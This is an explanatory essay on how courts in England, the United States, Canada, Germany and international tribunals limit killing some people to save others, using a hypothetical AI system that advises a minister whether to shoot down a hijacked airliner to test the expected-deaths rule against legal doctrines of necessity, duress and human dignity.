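# Legal limits on the state trading lives, and what they imply for AI decision support

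## What it means to trade lives, and how the law sorts such choices

Trading lives means choosing an option in which some people die, or become more likely to die, so that others live. Police commanders do it when they storm a theatre knowing that the assault will kill some hostages. Hospitals do it when they ration scarce ventilators, and air forces do it when they bomb an arms depot with houses nearby. Courts in several countries have ruled on such choices, and their rulings limit what officials may do. Some officials now also take advice from artificial intelligence (AI), but the rulings concerned ministers, doctors and soldiers, so any lesson for an AI adviser is an inference.

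### A hijacked aircraft and a 13% threshold

In an invented case, hijackers have seized an airliner with 150 people on board and turned it towards an office building where 1,000 people are at work. The defence minister can order a fighter to shoot it down over empty fields, which would kill all 150 and no one on the ground. If she waits, all 1,150 die if the hijackers fly into the building, but everyone lives if the hijackers only want a ransom or a place to land. An AI system uses the radar track, the radio traffic and the passenger list to estimate the probability of an attack and recommend what she should do.

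Suppose the designers built the system to minimise expected deaths, meaning the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the chance of that outcome and added up. Call the probability of an attack p. Shooting kills 150 people whatever the hijackers intend, while waiting leads to 1,150 × p expected deaths. The system therefore recommends shooting whenever p is above 150/1,150, or about 13%. If p is 10%, waiting leads to 115 expected deaths and the system recommends waiting; if p is 20%, the figure is 230 and the system recommends shooting.

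Counting only the difference that the missile makes gives the same threshold. If the attack is real, the people on board die either way and shooting saves 1,000 others. If there is no attack, shooting kills 150 people who would have landed safely. Shooting is expected to save more lives than it takes when 1,000 × p exceeds 150 × (1 − p), which means when p is above about 13%. That threshold looks low, because just above it the aircraft would have landed safely about 87 times in 100. It also depends on how many people are in the building. If the police can evacuate all but 100, the threshold rises to 150/250, or 60%.

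The arithmetic is correct, but it has very few inputs. The threshold would still be 13% if the passengers were 150 armed attackers, because innocence isn't part of the calculation. Neither is who does the killing, so 150 deaths from the government's missile count the same as 150 deaths from the hijackers' crash. A 20% probability based on a long record of similar hijackings also counts the same as a 20% that an analyst guessed from one garbled radio call. A defender of the rule could reply that a probability is supposed to sum up the evidence, weak or strong. But that reply works only if events rated at 20% happen about one time in five, and hijackings of this kind are probably too rare for anyone to check.

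### The distinctions lawyers use

Much of the law on taking life depends on facts that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether someone killed the victim or let him die. Someone who holds a swimmer under water until he drowns kills him, while a passer-by who only watches him drown lets him die and, in English law, commits no crime unless she had a duty to help. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, had to apply this distinction to a hospital patient. Anthony Bland had been in a persistent vegetative state, with no consciousness, for more than three years after the Hillsborough stadium disaster. The court held that his doctors could lawfully stop feeding him through a tube, although giving him a lethal injection would have been murder.

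Lord Goff, one of the judges in the House of Lords, admitted that this could be called hypocritical, since the injection would be quicker and kinder, but he still classed withdrawing life support as an omission. He also saw that bodily movement cannot be the test, because a malicious stranger who switches off the machine makes the same movement as the doctor, yet the stranger's conduct is not an omission. The difference lies in duty. An omission is unlawful only if it breaches a duty to the person who dies, and a doctor has no duty to continue treatment that is no longer in the patient's interests. Where there is a duty, letting someone die can be as criminal as killing them. Lord Keith, another of the judges, gave the example of a person in charge of a baby who fails to feed it and is guilty of at least manslaughter.

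English judges have applied the same reasoning to the state. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and in a later case about two patients in a vegetative state, the court read "deprivation of life" as a deliberate act by someone acting for the state. An omission breaches the article only where the state had a positive obligation to act, according to CASCAIDr's *NHS Trust A v M; NHS Trust B v H* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case. So the minister who fires and the minister who waits are in different legal positions even when the expected deaths are equal. Waiting still carries legal risk, because the state has a legal obligation, called the duty to protect, to take steps to save people from threats by others.

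Lawyers also distinguish intending a death from merely foreseeing it. A doctor may give a cancer patient painkillers knowing that they will shorten his life, but she may not give him a drug in order to end it. Lord Goff treated it as settled law that the doctor may give the painkillers. The minister might argue by analogy that she aims at the aircraft and only foresees the passengers' deaths, which do nothing to advance her plan. But Lord Goff based the rule on the patient's own best interests, and the patient who bears the risk of the drug also gets the relief. Nobody on the aircraft benefits from the missile, so the medical rule does not cover the minister's case without further argument.

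The law also distinguishes attackers from innocent third parties, people whose deaths would save others but who did not create the danger. Self-defence, which in most legal systems includes defending other people, covers a police officer who shoots a gunman about to fire on a crowd. It does not cover her if she shoots a bystander who is blocking her aim. She would then have to plead necessity, the claim that an otherwise criminal act was lawful or pardonable because it averted a greater harm. The hijacked airliner is a hard case partly because attackers and innocent people are in the same cabin, and a missile would kill both.

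### Identified and statistical lives

A miner trapped underground is an identified life, because rescuers know his name, and they may spend almost anything to reach him. The driver whom a new crash barrier will save next year is a statistical life, because no one will ever know who it was. Governments routinely and openly trade statistical lives against money. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

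The US Department of Transportation defines the value of a statistical life as the extra cost that people would be willing to bear for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. The name is a little misleading, because the figure is not the price of any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would jointly pay $14.2 million and one fewer of them would be expected to die. A barrier that prevents one expected death is then worth building at $10 million but not at $20 million, unless it brings other benefits. No court would hold that an official who rejected the $20 million barrier had killed someone.

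Economists and regulators disagree even here about how to count. The economist W. Kip Viscusi values years of life as well as lives, and uses death rates by industry and occupation to estimate the value of a year at $600,000 to $800,000, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's statistical life at twice the adult figure. Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the agency's approach, in a comment quoted in a *Federal Register* notice (2026). The US Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone because it regards its past figures as too uncertain, Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health*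 (2026). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, told critics that it would still consider lives saved, according to ABC News (2026).

Putting a price on each life doesn't change the minister's threshold, because multiplying both sides of the sum by $14.2 million leaves it at 13%. Pricing each year of life can change it. If the passengers are mostly students with 60 years ahead of them and the people in the building have 30, shooting now loses 9,000 years of life and waiting loses an expected 39,000 × p, so the threshold rises to about 23%. At a probability of 20%, a system that counts lives would recommend shooting and one that counts years would recommend waiting, so whoever chooses the unit makes part of the minister's decision for her. It is also doubtful that this method applies here at all, because it was built for decisions such as installing crash barriers, where nobody knows in advance whose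 lives will be saved, and here the airline has a list of the passengers' names.

### Justification and excuse

Suppose the minister gives the order and a prosecutor charges her. Her lawyers could offer two kinds of defence, a justification or an excuse. A justification makes the act lawful, so others may help with it. A man who breaks down a neighbour's door to reach a child in a fire is justified, and anyone may help him break it down. An excuse spares a person punishment, although the act remains unlawful. If robbers force a driver at gunpoint to take them from the bank, the driver may have an excuse, but a friend who knows the facts and volunteers to drive a second car does not share it.

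Lawyers disagree about whether necessity is an excuse or a justification. In the Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *Perka v The Queen* (1984), Justice Dickson treated it as an excuse for a person who had no other reasonable choice: "the act was wrong but it is excused because it was realistically unavoidable". Justice Wilson thought it could be a justification, but only where the accused was discharging a legally recognised duty. She added that a conflict between two legal duties does not by itself establish the justification. That would weaken the minister's claim to be justified, because the minister owes protection both to the people in the building and to the people in the cabin.

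Whether the order is justified or only excused matters for everyone below her. If it is justified, the pilot may fire and the ground crew may arm the aircraft. If she has only an excuse, they are helping with an unlawful killing and each needs an excuse of their own.

### Software that advises and software that acts

AI decision support is software that estimates, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides what such software does into describing, predicting and recommending, and one system may do any or all of these. The minister's system describes when it flags that the aircraft has left its route. It predicts when it estimates a 20% chance of an attack, and it recommends when it advises her to shoot. Only the recommendation needs a rule for trading lives,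 such as the 13% threshold, and someone has to choose that rule before the hijacking starts.

An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention once someone has switched it on. Blanchard and Bruun, who write about war rather than hijackings, say the practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms no one until a person believes the output and acts on it.

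That person is a weaker safeguard than she seems. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and a minister with four minutes and one screen has little to check it against. Changing a setting can also move a system across the boundary. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the same equipment can fall on either side of the line depending on how a military configures and commands it. The setting does not change who is legally responsible. In war, humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI.

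### Different courts, different answers

Judges in different countries share most of these distinctions but still reach different results. In September 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill one of them. Four months later the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a plea of necessity from Robert Latimer, a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her pain. *Necessity and Death*, an article in the *Alberta Law Review*, compares the two rulings and prefers the Canadian approach, arguing that necessity should not excuse intentional killing. The comparison is imperfect because Latimer's act saved nobody's life. A German case is much closer to the minister's problem. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the defence minister have a hijacked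 aircraft shot down. A German minister therefore has no statute to rely on if she fires on the 150. An English minister could try to argue from the case of the twins, though that ruling concerned a single operation on two infants.

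## Necessity: when a person may kill to save others

If the missile kills the 150 people on board, the minister can hardly plead self-defence, because the passengers attacked nobody. In England, she also could not argue that she only foresaw their deaths, because English judges treat a person as intending a death she knows is virtually certain. Sir Henry Brooke, in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*, gives the example of a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. He murders the crew even if he does not want them to die. The minister has a far better motive, but a good motive is no defence to murder. She would have to plead necessity, and for more than a century English lawyers learned that necessity was no defence to murder.

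### Four people in an open boat

On 5 July 1884 a storm forced the crew of an English yacht into an open boat, 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and a boy of about 17, Richard Parker, had two one-pound tins of turnips and no water except the rain they could catch. They caught a small turtle on the fourth day and finished it on the twelfth. On the twentieth day Dudley, with Stephens's agreement and against Brooks's wishes, killed Parker with a knife. All three men fed on the body, and four days later a passing ship picked them up.

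The jury at Exeter found the facts and left five judges in London to decide whether Dudley and Stephens were guilty of murder. Brooke connects this arrangement with official fears that local jurors would acquit. Many of the findings, which appear in the High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), helped the defence. The jury found that if the men had not eaten the body of the boy, Parker, they would probably have died before the ship came. It also found that Parker, weak from hunger and from drinking seawater, would probably have died before them, and that there was no appreciable chance of saving anyone except by killing someone. But it found no greater necessity for killing Parker than for killing any of the men. Dudley had suggested drawing lots, but Brooks had refused and nobody had asked Parker.

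The judges held that killing Parker was murder. Defence counsel had relied on old law books, but Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, concluded that "necessity" in those books meant self-defence against violence, and Parker had threatened no one. The one real authority for the defence was Francis Bacon, who thought a shipwrecked man could justifiably push another off a plank to save his own life. Coleridge replied that Bacon cited no authority for this. He allowed that it might be true in many conceivable circumstances, but if Bacon meant that a man may generally save himself by killing an innocent neighbour, it was not the law.

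Coleridge also denied that anyone has an absolute duty to stay alive, since captains, soldiers and sailors are sometimes bound to die for others. Lyons (2013) reports in *Slaughter of the Innocents* that the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams later called this irrelevant, because if the men had starved, they would not have died for anybody. The objection seems right, but it doesn't answer Coleridge's main worries. He asked who was to judge such a necessity, and feared that the man who profits from the killing would judge it for himself. He also asked how anyone could compare the value of lives, whether by strength, intellect or something else.

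Those worries apply less to the minister. She is safe on the ground and gains nothing from the deaths. Counting each life as one also avoids ranking people by strength or intellect, and she does not pick the victims from a group of equals as Dudley did. Coleridge's remark about chance is a stronger objection to her decision. He said that the sailors might have met a ship the next day, or no ship at all, and that Parker's death would have been useless in either case. If the probability of an attack is 20%, there is an 80% chance that the missile kills 150 people without preventing one.

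The ruling may not cover a minister who orders a fighter to fire on a hijacked plane. Coleridge said that the court was dealing with "a case of private homicide" and expressly excluded acts of war, including killings required of men serving the Crown in defence of their country. The court also quoted the seventeenth-century judge Sir Matthew Hale, who distinguished private necessity from necessity that concerns public justice and safety. The minister would be acting for the public. But a peacetime hijacking is a crime rather than an act of war, so a prosecutor would argue that the exclusion does not apply, and the judgment does not settle the point.

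### Sailors, passengers and lots

An American judge had taken a more permissive view 42 years earlier. In April 1841 the *William Brown*, sailing from Liverpool to Philadelphia, struck ice off Newfoundland. Nine of the crew and 33 passengers crowded into a leaking longboat. When the sea rose the following night, the first mate ordered the crew to lighten the boat but not to part husbands from wives. They threw 16 passengers overboard but no crew. According to Lyons, they threw the last two over the next morning, after the danger had passed and shortly before another ship rescued everyone still in the boat. Prosecutors charged one seaman, Alexander Holmes, because he was the only crew member they could find in Philadelphia, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*. They charged him with the manslaughter of Francis Askin, who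 had offered Holmes five sovereigns to let him live until morning and had promised to draw lots then.

In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), Justice Baldwin told the jury that necessity can make a killing lawful. If only one of two people can survive, and neither owes the other a special duty, neither commits a crime by saving himself in the struggle. He even allowed one sailor to fight another for Bacon's plank, which can keep only one man afloat. But the danger must be instant and overwhelming, and the killer must have no duty to put the victim's safety before his own. A sailor has that duty towards passengers. Baldwin thought the seamen needed to handle the boat had to stay, but any others had no right to save themselves by drowning passengers.

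Baldwin wanted people in an equal position to draw lots if there was time, and he would have let the others use force on a loser who resisted. A sailor's own opinion that the danger was great enough could not settle the matter, because the jury needed proof. The jury convicted Holmes after about 16 hours and recommended mercy. He got six months in prison and a $20 fine. In 1884 Coleridge agreed with the result but called its ground "somewhat strange". He seems to have thought that Baldwin wanted the people in the boat to vote.

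Under Baldwin's rule, three starving sailors who had drawn lots fairly might have gone free, but Coleridge gave no sign that a fair draw would have saved Dudley from conviction. Baldwin's rule about duty is also useful outside lifeboats. It places the risk first on the people whose job is to bear it, regardless of how many lives are at stake.

### The conjoined twins

English law stayed roughly where Coleridge had left it until 2000. In 1987 the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Howe* that someone who kills an innocent person under threat of death has no defence to murder. In 2000 a hospital in Manchester asked the courts whether its surgeons could separate conjoined baby girls, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Without surgery, Jodie's heart would fail and both would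 die, probably within three to six months. If the surgeons cut the artery, Mary would die within minutes and Jodie would probably live a fairly normal life. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused consent.

The first judge allowed the operation by treating it as withdrawing Mary's blood supply, comparable to withdrawing Anthony Bland's feeding tube. The Court of Appeal rejected that comparison in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) because cutting an artery is a positive act. Its judges still allowed the operation, each for different reasons.

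Lord Justice Ward began with the doctors' duty not to kill Mary and their duty to save Jodie. Because the doctors could not perform both, he concluded that they could choose the lesser evil. He built on Justice Wilson's view in *Perka* that necessity can justify an act that discharges a legal duty, but did not follow her in ruling out necessity as a justification for killing. He compared how much each girl could gain from the operation, and only Jodie could gain anything. He denied that he was ranking the girls' worth.

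Ward's second argument was close to self-defence. He argued that Mary was killing Jodie by drawing on Jodie's blood, and compared Mary to a six-year-old boy who is shooting other children in a playground. The boy is too young to commit a crime, but in Ward's view anyone may kill him to save the others. On this argument, Mary is blameless but not an innocent third party, because the danger comes from her body. Brooke, who sat on the case, recalls that neither of the other judges accepted the comparison.

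Lord Justice Robert Walker held that Mary's death was not the purpose of the operation and that she would die because her own body could not sustain her. He also thought the operation was in her interests, since it would give her a separate body and her life held no benefit for her. Ward and Brooke did not think an operation that killed Mary could be in her best interests.

Lord Justice Brooke was the one who relied on necessity in general. He took three conditions from the Victorian judge Sir James Stephen:

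- The act is needed to avoid inevitable and irreparable evil.
- It does no more than is reasonably necessary for that purpose.
- The evil it inflicts is not disproportionate to the evil it avoids.

Stephen's own version was narrower, covering only harm to the person acting or to "others whom he was bound to protect". He added that it did not extend to shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat a boy. The surgeons had a duty to protect Jodie, so leaving those words out made no difference in the Manchester case, but it could matter a good deal for a passer-by with no such duty.

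Brooke then had to deal with *Dudley*, where Coleridge had asked who would judge the necessity and how anyone could compare lives. Brooke answered that Mary was "self-designated for a very early death", so nobody had to choose a victim. Coleridge had also feared that a defence of necessity would cut law off from morality. Brooke replied that sincere people disagreed about what was moral in the twins' case. The Archbishop of Westminster thought it immoral to end Mary's life, others thought it immoral to let Jodie die, and a court was not equipped to decide between them. Stephen had worried that people would too readily use such exceptions at the risk of others' lives. Brooke thought the danger small here, because such operations are very rare and doctors nearly always have time to ask a court first.

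That last reply may be the strongest part of his reasoning. Three judges, rather than the surgeons, judged the necessity after hearing lawyers for each twin and getting a second medical opinion from another hospital. The minister has only four minutes, which is too short for a similar process.

### Is "designated for death" a principle?

Brooke borrowed the idea of designation partly from rabbis who had advised the parents of conjoined twins in the United States in 1977. The rabbis compared the weaker twin to a man whose parachute has failed and who grabs the legs of another parachutist. If one parachute can't hold both, the other parachutist may kick him away, because the falling man was already "designated for death". They also thought that if bandits surrounded a caravan and promised to let the rest go in return for one named traveller, the others could hand him over.

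The man without a parachute is already dying, whereas the traveller is healthy and has been "designated" only by the bandits' demand. If a demand is enough, any kidnapper can make it lawful to kill someone by naming him. So a court would need to limit the phrase before using it in another case.

Tamblyn (2015), in *Necessity and Murder*, tries to supply one. He objects that both twins were going to die because they were joined, so calling Mary alone "designated" explains nothing, and that "self-designated" wrongly suggests she consented. He proposes three conditions instead: a group of people are virtually certain to die together, soon and from the same cause; some of them can live only if someone kills a particular member of the group; and no other death would save anyone. He argues that the killing should be lawful when all three are met, because it is better to save some lives than none.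 The killer need not belong to the group.

Tamblyn's rule explains *Dudley* better than designation does. Parker was the most likely of the four to die, so in a loose sense he was designated too, yet the court convicted. On Tamblyn's account, the defence failed because killing any of the four would have fed the others. His rule also fits an incident that Brooke discussed, in which nobody had to select the victim because only one man was in the way. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, a young man froze with fear on a rope ladder, blocking the only way out for dozens of people in the water. After at least ten minutes, an army corporal told others to push him off. Nobody saw him again, and no prosecution followed.

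The rule is less clear about timing. Tamblyn would require death to be imminent, but the twins had months and perhaps longer, so he relaxes the condition where the only chance to save anyone is to act now. That is sensible, but the further off death is, the more the decision depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Brooke and Tamblyn both cite the climber Simon Yates, who cut the rope holding his partner, Joe Simpson, because Simpson's weight was about to pull him off the mountain. The case is a standard example of a doomed man whose death would save another, but Simpson survived the fall.

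In English law, "designated for death" is a description of Mary in one judge's reasons. Tamblyn concedes that the judges did not share a single ground of decision. Ward limited the case to facts where it is impossible to save X without killing Y, Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and Y is incapable of living independently under any circumstances. Tamblyn's rule could become a principle, and straightforward cases such as the rope ladder support it, but no English court has adopted it.

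### Codes that count lives and codes that refuse to

The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, published its Model Penal Code in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, provided that this harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent and that the legislature has not excluded the defence. A judge or jury decides which harm is greater, so a man cannot use the defence merely because he sincerely values his money above a stranger's life.

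The Model Penal Code's necessity section does not exclude homicide. In the official commentary, which Lyons quotes at length, the drafters treat every life as equal in value and conclude that a "numerical preponderance" of lives saved should make the killing lawful, so long as the choice among lives is not unfair. They imagine someone who breaches a dike to save a town, knowing that the water will drown the people on a farm. The Code would allow this, but Tamblyn's rule would forbid it unless the flood was going to kill the people on the farm anyway.

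Cohan (2006), in *Homicide by Necessity*, finds that American courts almost always refuse the necessity defence for intentional homicide, and that legislatures in Missouri and Kentucky have excluded it by statute. By contrast, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* gives the example of a crew who throw passengers out of an overloaded boat, and endorses the defence if all its conditions are met. Lyons doubts that Holmes could have met the conditions under the Model Penal Code, because nobody showed that the boat would have sunk unless all 16 went over. He also doubts that Dudley could have met them, because killing Parker only improved the men's chances of living until a ship came.

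German law gives different answers on justification and excuse. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a present danger if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. On the prevailing view, one life never outweighs another, and the number of lives on each side makes no difference. A minority of scholars would make an exception for people who are certain to die anyway, such as the climber on the rope. Most reply that the last minutes of a life count as much as the rest.

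Section 35 offers only an excuse. It covers a person who breaks the law to avert a present danger to the life, limb or liberty of himself, a relative or someone close to him. A man who pushes another off Bacon's plank can therefore go unpunished, but his act stays unlawful, so the other man may fight back. The excuse generally fails if the person caused the danger himself or has a special duty to face it, as a soldier or firefighter does.

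International judges split on the same problem in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, he and others shot about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys at a farm. He estimated he had killed about 70 of them. He said he had refused at first and that his superiors had told him to join the victims if he felt sorry for them. In October 1997 the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Duress can only reduce his sentence, and Erdemović eventually received five years.

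Antonio Cassese, one of the two dissenters, would have allowed the defence under strict conditions: an imminent threat to life or limb, no way of escape, a crime no worse than the threatened harm, and a situation the accused did not bring about. He accepted that a man who kills to save himself will rarely meet the third condition, but thought he could meet it if the victims would have died whatever he did. If Erdemović had refused, other soldiers would have shot the same 70 people and him too. But every member of a firing squad can make this argument, even though the massacre depends on the squad as a whole. The majority wanted a clear rule that would influence soldiers' conduct, and they rejected this weighing of lives.

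The states that drafted the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court the following year did not adopt the majority's rule. Article 31(1)(d) excludes criminal responsibility for a person who acts under a threat of imminent death or serious injury to himself or someone else. He must act necessarily and reasonably, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he seeks to avoid. The article makes no exception for killing. Its wording even seems to allow killing one person to save one other, which section 3.02 would not.

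| Rule | May a person kill an innocent person? | Conditions | Justification or excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dudley*, High Court | No | Acts of war left aside | Neither |
| *United States v. Holmes* | Sometimes | Instant danger; no duty to put the victim first; lots if time allows | Justification |
| Brooke's reasons in the twins' case | Yes, on those facts | Inevitable evil; no more force than necessary; proportionate harm | Justification, though he saw no sharp line in English law |
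| Model Penal Code § 3.02 | Yes | Belief in necessity; greater harm avoided; no statutory exclusion | Justification |
| German Criminal Code § 34 | No, on the prevailing view | Protected interest must substantially outweigh the other | Justification |
| German Criminal Code § 35 | The act stays unlawful but may go unpunished | Danger to oneself or someone close; no duty to bear it | Excuse |
| *Erdemović*, majority | No | Duress can reduce the sentence | Neither |
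| *Erdemović*, Cassese | Rarely | Imminent threat; no escape; proportionate harm; danger not self-inflicted | Complete defence, usually classed as an excuse |
| Rome Statute, Article 31(1)(d) | Possibly | Imminent threat; necessary and reasonable act; no greater harm intended | Not classified |

### The airliner under each rule

None of these courts decided a case about a hijacked airliner, so how their rules apply to the minister can only be inferred. Her case is easiest if the attack is certain. Brooke discussed a similar case, in which an aircraft with no one at the controls is running out of fuel and heading for a densely populated town. He thought the reasoning about the rope ladder would apply, because the people inside were going to die anyway and nobody would be selecting them for death. In his later talk, he asked whether shooting down the same aircraft would be murder and, if not,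 why not. Tamblyn is more confident and says that necessity would "surely" make it lawful to shoot down an aircraft in an attack like those of 11 September 2001.

Ward's version of the twins' case would not help her even then, because the passengers are healthy people who could live for decades, and the hijackers, not the passengers, threaten the building. *Dudley* would not help her either, unless a court read its exclusion of war broadly or followed Brooke in distinguishing the case.

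Her actual case is harder than one involving an empty fuel tank, because hijackers can change their minds. At a 20% probability of attack, the passengers will probably land, so their deaths are not virtually certain and Tamblyn's rule forbids the missile. Brooke's first condition, which requires an inevitable evil, most likely forbids it too. Baldwin would have asked for proof of an overwhelming danger. His rule about duty might also oblige the fighter pilot to run risks himself first, such as flying close enough to see into the cockpit.

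Section 3.02 is closest to the AI system's calculation, but it does not clearly set the same 13% threshold. The minister must believe that shooting is necessary to avoid the deaths in the building, and at 20% she believes there will probably be no deaths to avoid. Her lawyers could reply that every defence of this kind depends on probabilities. Hawaii's commentary makes this point about self-defence, since no one can be sure that an attacker with a raised knife will strike. But the commentary refers to a high probability of disaster, and 20% is not high. If she carelessly misjudged the danger, she could also lose the defence against a lesser charge, such as negligent homicide.

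Requiring near-certainty can lead to more deaths. Suppose a court reads "virtually certain" as 99% and the system estimates the probability at 90%. Waiting then leads to 1,035 expected deaths and shooting to 150, yet the minister may not shoot. The evidence may improve as the aircraft gets closer, but by then it may be over houses instead of fields. Tamblyn says that the defence would defeat its purpose if it made people wait until the one chance of saving anyone had gone. This addresses the problem of delay but not that of doubt, because he still requires certainty that acting now is the only way to save anyone.

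In the system's calculation, emptying most of the building only raises the probability threshold. But under Brooke's second condition, a minister who could have emptied the building in time and did not try might have no defence at any probability, because the killing was more than she reasonably needed to do.

The international rules have little bearing on shooting down a hijacked aircraft. *Erdemović* concerned a soldier whose own life was under threat, so it would matter only if, say, someone forced the fighter pilot at gunpoint to fire. The majority would then deny the pilot a complete defence, and Cassese would ask whether the passengers were going to die anyway. Article 31(1)(d) does cover threats to other people, and 150 deaths are a smaller harm than 1,000. But it applies only to crimes such as genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and a single shot at a hijacked aircraft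 in peacetime would probably be none of these.

In Germany, the probability of the attack makes no difference under § 34, because 1,000 lives do not outweigh 150 even if the attack is certain. Section 35 would not excuse the minister for saving strangers. If her son worked in the building, she could try to rely on it, though a court might hold that her office obliged her to bear the danger. German lawyers trace the refusal to weigh lives to the constitution's guarantee of human dignity, which binds the minister whether or not a prosecutor becomes involved.

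## Human dignity: why Germany's state may not shoot down a plane with passengers

Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges the state to respect and protect it. Yet from January 2005 to February 2006, a statute allowed the defence minister to order a fighter to shoot down a hijacked airliner with passengers aboard. Six frequent flyers persuaded the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down the statute.

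### The power to shoot

On 5 January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and circled over Frankfurt's banking district. He threatened to fly into the headquarters of the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Police evacuated the city centre while two fighter jets and a police helicopter tracked him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was a confused man acting alone. He got his call, landed and did not resist arrest.

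That incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Aviation Security Act. President Horst Köhler signed it despite his doubts about whether it was constitutional, according to the constitutional lawyer Oliver Lepsius in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft*.

Under the Act, the armed forces first had to observe a suspicious aircraft and try to warn and divert it. If that failed, they could force it off course, make it land, threaten to fire or fire warning shots. As a last resort, section 14(3) allowed them to attack the aircraft, but only if they had to assume from the circumstances that someone would use it to kill people and nothing else could avert the danger. Only the defence minister or the minister's deputy in cabinet could give the order.

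Parliament set no percentage for when a minister must assume an attack, but a 20% chance would hardly be enough. The AI system's 13% threshold would therefore have been too low even under section 14(3). But the section, like the system, did not distinguish between hijackers and passengers.

The complainants were four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). German courts normally hear such a complaint only from someone the law directly affects. The judges accepted that frequent flyers met this test, since nobody could reasonably expect them to wait until their own plane was targeted before suing.

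### Why the dignity ground matters most

In 2006 the court struck down section 14(3) for two separate reasons, one concerning the passengers and the other the use of the armed forces. The Basic Law lets the armed forces help the police after a natural disaster or a particularly grave accident, but the court held that this help could not include military weapons. It also held that the whole cabinet must decide in an emergency affecting more than one federal state, whereas the Act let the defence minister decide when time was short.

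Parliament could have removed both obstacles by amending the constitution, which takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. But Article 79(3) forbids Parliament from amending away the guarantee of dignity. Lepsius complains that the court "decided more than it had to decide" and could have stopped after the military point. That is true, but if the judges had stopped there, a large enough majority could have brought section 14(3) back.

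### From dignity to the passengers

The court's argument about dignity has five steps:

1. Every human life is equally valuable, and every person has dignity, whatever their condition and however long they have left to live.
2. Parliament may pass laws that limit the right to life, but those laws may not violate dignity.
3. The state violates dignity when it turns a person into a mere object of its action and so calls into question their status as someone with rights.
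4. People on a hijacked aircraft can neither influence nor escape what the state does to them, and a state that shoots the aircraft down kills them as a means to save others.
5. Such a state treats them as mere objects, so no statute may authorise it to shoot.

The third step is the object formula, the German constitutional test that the state may not treat a person as a mere object of its action. Lepsius traces it to the 1950s. Its wording is vague, because the state treats people as objects in some sense whenever it quarantines a traveller or takes a farmer's field for a railway. The test depends nearly entirely on the word "mere", and the court accepted that judges have to decide case by case whether the state has gone that far. The argument therefore depends heavily on what is special about the passengers, which is the fourth step.

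That step rests partly on the passengers' helplessness, but the people in the office building are helpless too. Later in the judgment, when discussing an aircraft with only attackers on board, the court noted that people in the target area typically cannot get out of the way. Helplessness may be a reason to protect both groups, but it can't explain why the state must spare the passengers at the expense of the office workers.

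The claim that the state kills the passengers "as a means" is also open to objection. Dudley clearly killed Parker as a means, because he needed the body for food. The minister does not need the passengers, since shooting down the plane would protect the building just as well if none were aboard. A critic could therefore call their deaths a side effect that she foresees and regrets.

The court seems to have meant something broader by the word. It objected that the state decides "unilaterally" whether the passengers will live, although they have done nothing wrong and are themselves victims the state ought to protect. This is a recognisable kind of disrespect, whether or not the passengers' bodies are useful to anyone. But the objection holds only if killing the passengers wrongs them more than letting the office workers die wrongs the office workers, which the court's critics reject.

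Lepsius thinks the judges also separated the right to life from human dignity, which the court had treated as closely joined since an abortion ruling of 1975. The Basic Law allows statutes to limit the right to life but not dignity. If only the right to life had been at stake in 2006, the government could therefore have argued for weighing the lives in the aircraft against those on the ground. On Lepsius's reading, the statute was unconstitutional because of how it treated the passengers in law, rather than because they would die. He admits that the court did not say this openly. It still described life as the "vital basis" of dignity and cited the two rights together, so his reading is possible but goes beyond the text.

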